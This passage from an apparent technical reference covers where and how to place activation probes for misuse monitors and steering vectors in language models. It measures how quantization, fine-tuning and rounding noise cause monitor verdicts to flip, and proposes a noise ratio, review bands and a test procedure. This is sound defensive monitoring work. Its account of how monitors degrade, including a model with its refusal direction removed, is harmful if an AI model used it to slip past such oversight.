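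Each block normalizes the residual stream, so the effect of adding αv depends on its length relative to the stream's. Strengths therefore aren't directly comparable across models. Bhandari and Wade scaled all their vectors to length 1, which makes α the length of the added vector. At the layers they steered, the stream's average length ranged from 9.4 in Llama to 403.3 in Gemma, so a strength of 8 is 85% of that length in Llama but only 2% in Gemma.

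The strengths at which reasoning-length steering caused almost no failed answers varied just as widely:

| Model | Length of the stream | Usable strengths | As a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | −64% to +85% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | ±38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to +40 | ±15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to +200 | ±50% |

The largest usable strength differs by a factor of 50 between Mistral and Gemma. As a share of the stream's length, the largest and smallest limits differ by a factor of less than 6. A developer can therefore choose a share r and set

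α = r × ‖h‖

as a starting point for a new model. The remaining differences are too large to skip testing, since a push of 50% works in Gemma but would be far too strong for Qwen.

Part of the remaining difference may come from massive activations, which inflate the average activation length if the average includes attention sinks. A median over ordinary tokens avoids this.

Papers also define the strength α differently. Makarov doesn't scale the vector to length 1, so a strength of 3 means three times the full difference between the averages. Before copying a strength from a paper, a developer needs to know the length of the vector it multiplies.

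Quantizing a model changes the required steering strength much less than switching to another model. In the sentiment test, INT8 and NF4 models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the fp16 strength to reach the same effect, and quantization did not consistently raise or lower the requirement. For Qwen or Gemma, such a change would usually stay within the usable range. Mistral has less room because its answers began to fail about one step beyond a strength of 4. An operator should therefore count its failed answers again after quantizing it.

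## Choosing a layer and token position for a monitor or steering vector

A monitor that classifies users' requests should normally read the last token of the prompt, at a layer between halfway and about three-quarters of the way through the network. Rounding has little effect on the choice of layer, because numerical noise changes slowly with depth, while the signal a probe needs is weak in the first few blocks and strong from the middle onward. Rounding matters more for the choice of token, because generated text can change with the serving configuration.

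### Accuracy and noise by depth

At the last prompt token, Khatri's probes for film reviews were right 75.1% of the time after block 3, and 89.7% to 90.0% of the time at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth. Moving the probe from block 3 to the middle of the model therefore removes more than half of its errors. The deeper blocks were typically 1.6 times as noisy as block 3, but even at the last block, changing the batch size in bf16 flipped only 0.14% of classifications.

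Khatri took no readings between block 3 and half depth, so accuracy may level off well before the middle. Khatri also counted flips only at the last block, so there are no published counts to compare across layers. The nearest substitute is the average change in accuracy when the configuration changes. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 percentage points across the four depths, and from 0.04 to 0.37 across the four token positions.

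Early blocks do badly because few attention steps have brought in information from the rest of the sentence. Khatri observes that the activation after block 3 mostly reflects the current token. A probe that averages over every token should suffer less from this, since it gets information about each word directly.

Duan tested frozen probes at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 in models with 26 and 28 layers. Quantization did almost no harm at any layer. LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUC at most layers, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle. This is only weak evidence for avoiding the middle layers, because the QLoRA runs covered only safety training. An operator who fine-tunes a model can't protect a probe by moving it to another layer, and has to retest it whichever layer it uses.

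Kramár and colleagues at Google took activations from the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is consistent with these results. They report no comparison of layers, so their choice is a sensible convention rather than a finding. They also didn't test probes that combine every layer, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use.

### Danger recognition under INT8 and INT4

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured layer by layer, without training a probe, how well six models distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones that contain alarming words. They estimated how a small change in each layer's residual stream affects the final residual stream, averaged over 100 ordinary texts. They used this average to translate the activation at the end of the prompt into a ranking of vocabulary words, then counted how many of the top 100 were on a fixed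 list of safety words such as "illegal" and "cannot". Each layer's score is its AUC, the chance that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless one.

In five of the models, AUC was near 0.5 in the early layers, rose sharply, and leveled off at 0.9 to 0.98 through the middle and late layers. In the table, a layer is useful if its AUC differs from 0.5 by more than 0.2. Overlap is the number of layers useful both before and after quantization, divided by the number useful in either case. The last column gives the change in AUC when the counts from all layers are added together.

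| Model | Best layer | Useful layers | Overlap, INT8 | Overlap, INT4 | Change in AUC, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 of 41 | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 27 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.041 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 35 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 21 of 35 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.95 | +0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 35 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.006 |

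The best layers lie about 60% to 75% of the way through the model, and quantization hardly moves the useful region. One exception is a Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, which had only two useful layers, neither of which was still useful after quantization to INT8 or INT4.

A second word list, for willingness to comply ("sure", "step", "guide"), was much less stable. In the five models above, it separated the prompts in only one to ten layers, and the overlap under INT4 ranged from 0 to 0.90. Part of the instability comes from the cutoff, since a layer just above it can fall below it after a tiny change. Still, a signal spread over many layers is a safer basis for a monitor than one that appears in only one or two.

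These results show where the information is, but not whether an old monitor can still use it. Prosvirnin and colleagues recomputed their translation for every quantized model, whereas an operator would usually keep the old probe. Their method also understates how much information early layers hold, because it detects only the information in an activation that can be expressed in words. Duan's trained probes reached an AUC of at least 0.75 on the original model in every completed case, including at layer 4.

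### A margin-to-noise ratio for each layer

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right, and relative error measures how far the activations move. Neither gives the flip rate at a particular layer. This reference proposes a ratio that does so approximately:

R_l = m_l / σ_l

Computing it involves running the same texts under two serving configurations and scoring both runs with the probe for layer l. The noise spread σ_l is the standard deviation of the change in score between the two runs, w · δ. The class margin m_l is the 5th percentile of the texts' distances from the threshold.

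The ratio converts directly into a flip rate. If the closest 5% of texts are spread evenly around the threshold, their density is 0.05 / 2m_l. If the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, its average size is 0.8σ_l. Multiplying the two gives

flip rate ≈ 0.02 / R_l

Khatri's flip rate of 0.14% would correspond to a ratio of about 14. Multiplying all of a probe's weights by ten does not change the ratio. Nobody has yet tested whether using the ratio to choose layers leads to better choices than using accuracy alone.

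The following illustrative comparison assumes two equally common classes whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, and accuracies like those Khatri measured. The unit is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The noise is 1% of that at block 3, and grows by a factor of 1.3 by the middle of the network and 1.6 by the end.

| | Block 3 | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
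| Accuracy | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Noise spread | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Class margin | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Ratio | 7.9 | 11 | 8.9 |
| Expected flips | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.22% |

Block 3 has the least noise but the most flipped verdicts, because its classes overlap and leave more texts near the threshold. The last block would need about 1.8 times block 3's noise before its verdicts flipped more often than block 3's. Some of Khatri's comparisons exceed that factor, which is a reason to measure the noise.

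The flip rates, however, differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the error rates differ by 15 points. Choosing by the ratio alone could select a probe that is consistently wrong, so a developer should first discard every layer whose accuracy is clearly below the best and use the ratio only to choose among the rest.

A misuse monitor's threshold lies far out in the tail of harmless traffic, so 5% is too large a share. The developer can replace it with a smaller share q of ordinary requests, and the flip rate is then roughly 0.4q / R_l.

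### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

Khatri's probes were less accurate further from the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes on film reviews averaged 87.4% accuracy at the end of the prompt, 83.5% at generated token 5 and 75.4% at token 20. Accuracy was similarly stable across probe types. At generated tokens, changing the configuration moved accuracy by an average of 0.33 points for linear probes and 0.24 and 0.28 points for the two kinds of neural network.

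Using only the first few generated tokens reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because 8% of the texts that diverged between two runs already differed at the first generated token.

The end of the prompt is the obvious position for a monitor that classifies the request. Reading there requires no extra computation, and both runs have processed identical text by that point. Khatri's two tasks favor this position, though, because neither depends on the model's reply. A monitor for harmful answers has to read the answer, and it may need more upkeep. In a check of 12 cases, Duan found that model updates lowered AUC by 0.082 for monitors on the response and 0.030 for monitors on the prompt.

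### Where to add a steering vector

A steering vector added at an early layer passes through more blocks, which gives the model more computation to act on it but also more chances to damp it. A vector added at a late layer avoids most of the damping, but few blocks remain to turn it into behavior.

Hahami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was much better at comparing the strengths of added vectors when they were added at an early layer. They added vectors of different strengths to two sentences and asked the model which had the stronger vector. It answered correctly up to 83% of the time when the vectors were added at layer 3, but averaged 47%, about chance, when they were added at layers 15 to 30.

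In the five-sentence task mentioned earlier, the answer forms slowly across layers. When the researchers disturbed one sentence at layer 2, every attention head at layer 3 shifted its attention most toward that sentence. But converting the residual stream directly into an answer gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

This probably exaggerates the advantage for ordinary steering, because the model had to carry information from one token to another and compare sentences. A vector for cheerful language can act directly on the token the model is about to produce, and earlier results with last-layer vectors show that this sometimes works well.

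Moving a steering vector can also change its side effects. When Hahami and colleagues asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, vectors at layer 0 raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 1.66 on average, while vectors at layer 24 lowered it by 0.41. A developer who moves a vector therefore has to repeat the tests for unwanted effects.

The usual compromise is a layer at mid-depth, where the residual stream represents abstract properties well enough for a difference of averages to capture them and half the blocks remain. Bhandari and Wade chose half depth for all four of their models before collecting data: layer 14 of 28, layer 16 of 32 in two models, and layer 21 of 42. But they tested only one layer per model, so their results can't show that half depth is best. Their earlier pilot at layer 13 suggested that quantized models need 10%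 to 20% more steering strength, but this didn't recur at the layers they finally used.

Rounding error gives almost no reason to prefer one layer or token position over another. Suppose each activation carries independent noise equal to 1% of the residual stream's norm, and a developer computes a vector by averaging the activations from 100 texts with a trait and subtracting the average from 100 texts without it. The noise in the vector is about 0.14% of the stream's norm. If the vector's norm is 10% of the stream's, the noise changes its direction by less than one degree. For comparison, the INT8 vectors in Bhandari and Wade's tests differed from the fp16 ones by roughly 4 to 9 degrees. Running both sets of texts at the same batch size also cancels any offset that batch size adds equally to all the activations.

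### Re-encoding generated text

To get a repeatable monitor score for generated text, the server can store the tokens of the finished answer, run them through the model again under one fixed configuration, and apply the probe to the resulting activations. The configuration has to fix the order of addition, for example with batch-invariant kernels, and the developer should train the probe on activations produced the same way.

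Khatri recommends this as one of three options, alongside batch-invariant generation and measuring the monitor's flip rate, but didn't test it. The reasoning is sound, because the same text and arithmetic must give the same score. However, this method doesn't make the generated text repeatable. If a steering vector was active during generation, it must also be applied in the second pass.

The second pass uses up much of the compute that a probe saves, though less if the probe is at mid-depth. A probe halfway through the network needs only the first half of the blocks, so the second pass takes about half the arithmetic of a full one. It also processes all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The second pass may still take too much compute to run on every request, but it takes little when run only for appeals and audits.

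### Averaging over tokens and layers

Averaging over n tokens reduces noise, but only the part that the tokens don't share. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the spread by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors at different tokens are uncorrelated, averaging over ten tokens reduces the noise to 32% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging over ten tokens reduces it to 53%, and averaging over a hundred reduces it only to 46%. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, because later tokens reuse the same cache, but nobody has measured the correlation. Averaging also doesn't correct for the differences that arise when two runs produce different words.

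The way a monitor combines its scores affects detection accuracy far more than sensitivity to rounding errors. Kramár and colleagues tried a linear probe with a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight. On very long prompts, it missed only 1.7% of attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless prompts. A plain average flagged 0.5%, and the ten-token design they selected flagged 1.2%. Taking the maximum score across windows doesn't amplify rounding errors, because the maximum can't change by more than the largest change in any window's score.

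Combining layers is harder to justify on numerical grounds. Neighboring layers share much of the same error, so averaging them should cancel less error than averaging unrelated measurements would. Combining layers may still protect against a single layer damaged by quantization, as the six-layer probes described earlier suggest, but it requires a larger probe and more activations to extract.

### A review band around the threshold

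When rounding flips a monitor's decision, the score is nearly always close to the threshold, so an operator can recheck those cases. The two-threshold setup that Kramár and colleagues tested already rechecks such cases with a language model, though for a different reason. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Past a certain point, sending more requests made the results worse.

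A band meant to catch flips caused by rounding can be far narrower. Extending it three times the noise spread on either side of the threshold should catch nearly all of them. With a ratio of 11, as in the middle block above, that band contains about 1.4% of texts. For the earlier example of a monitor that flags 500 harmless prompts in a million, it contains about 110 in a million.

For the second look, the server can run the text again under a fixed configuration and apply the same probe, rather than use a language model, whose answer may also vary with rounding. A text at the edge of the band may get this second pass in one run and not in another, but its score is far enough from the threshold that the verdict should be the same. This is probably the best tradeoff of all the options, because it makes most verdicts repeatable and reprocesses only a small share of the traffic. It hasn't been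 tested, and it would miss a rare error larger than three times the usual spread.

### Converting bf16 activations to fp32

Converting a stored bf16 activation to fp32 does not recover the precision lost to rounding, because it only adds 16 zero bits. If the server rounded an exact value of 256.9 to 256, the converted value is still 256. The conversion also can't undo the error's effect on later blocks that used the rounded value.

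Khatri's data make this concrete. Khatri converted every activation to fp32 before storing it, and the differences between bf16 runs were still there.

It is worth converting the activation to higher precision before the probe computes w · x + b, because this prevents the probe from adding its own rounding error and takes almost no compute for a single vector. To reduce the error already in the activation, the server has to use more precision while the model is running.

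### A test procedure

An operator can choose a layer and check its stability in an afternoon or two with the following steps.

1. Pick configurations that cover real use: the smallest and largest batch sizes, uneven text lengths, and every chip, number format and GPU count in service. Run one configuration twice. If those two runs differ, something other than the configuration is varying.
2. Collect about 1,000 labeled texts for testing, separate from the training texts, and a larger sample of ordinary traffic. Use several lengths, since batch size happens to have no effect at some of them. Save the activations at the end of the prompt from about five depths, and reject any that contain NaN or infinity.
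3. Train probes at each depth on one configuration, with several random seeds. Discard the depths that perform clearly worse at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use.
4. Score the test texts under every configuration. For each remaining depth, compute the average change in score, the noise spread, the class margin and their ratio. About 200 texts give the spread to within 5% or so. With 1,000 texts, about 50 fall inside the class margin, which gives the margin to within about 15%. An average change far from zero means that the threshold needs adjusting.
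5. Count the actual flips as well, text by text. If they far exceed the estimate, the noise probably has rare large values that the standard deviation doesn't describe well.
6. For a monitor on generated text, feed the same recorded answer through both configurations and count the flips. Then let both configurations generate freely and count again. The increase shows how much changed wording contributes.
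7. For a steering vector, compute a separate vector at about a third, half and two-thirds of the depth. Adjust each strength until the effects match, then compare accuracy on other tasks and the number of failed answers. Repeat the best one under a second configuration.
8. Set the review band from the measured noise and confirm the final choice on texts that played no part in it.
9. After quantizing the model, spot-check the monitor. After any fine-tuning, repeat the whole test. If there are too many probes to check at once, start with those most likely to fail. With time to check only 30% of them, Duan's predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing.
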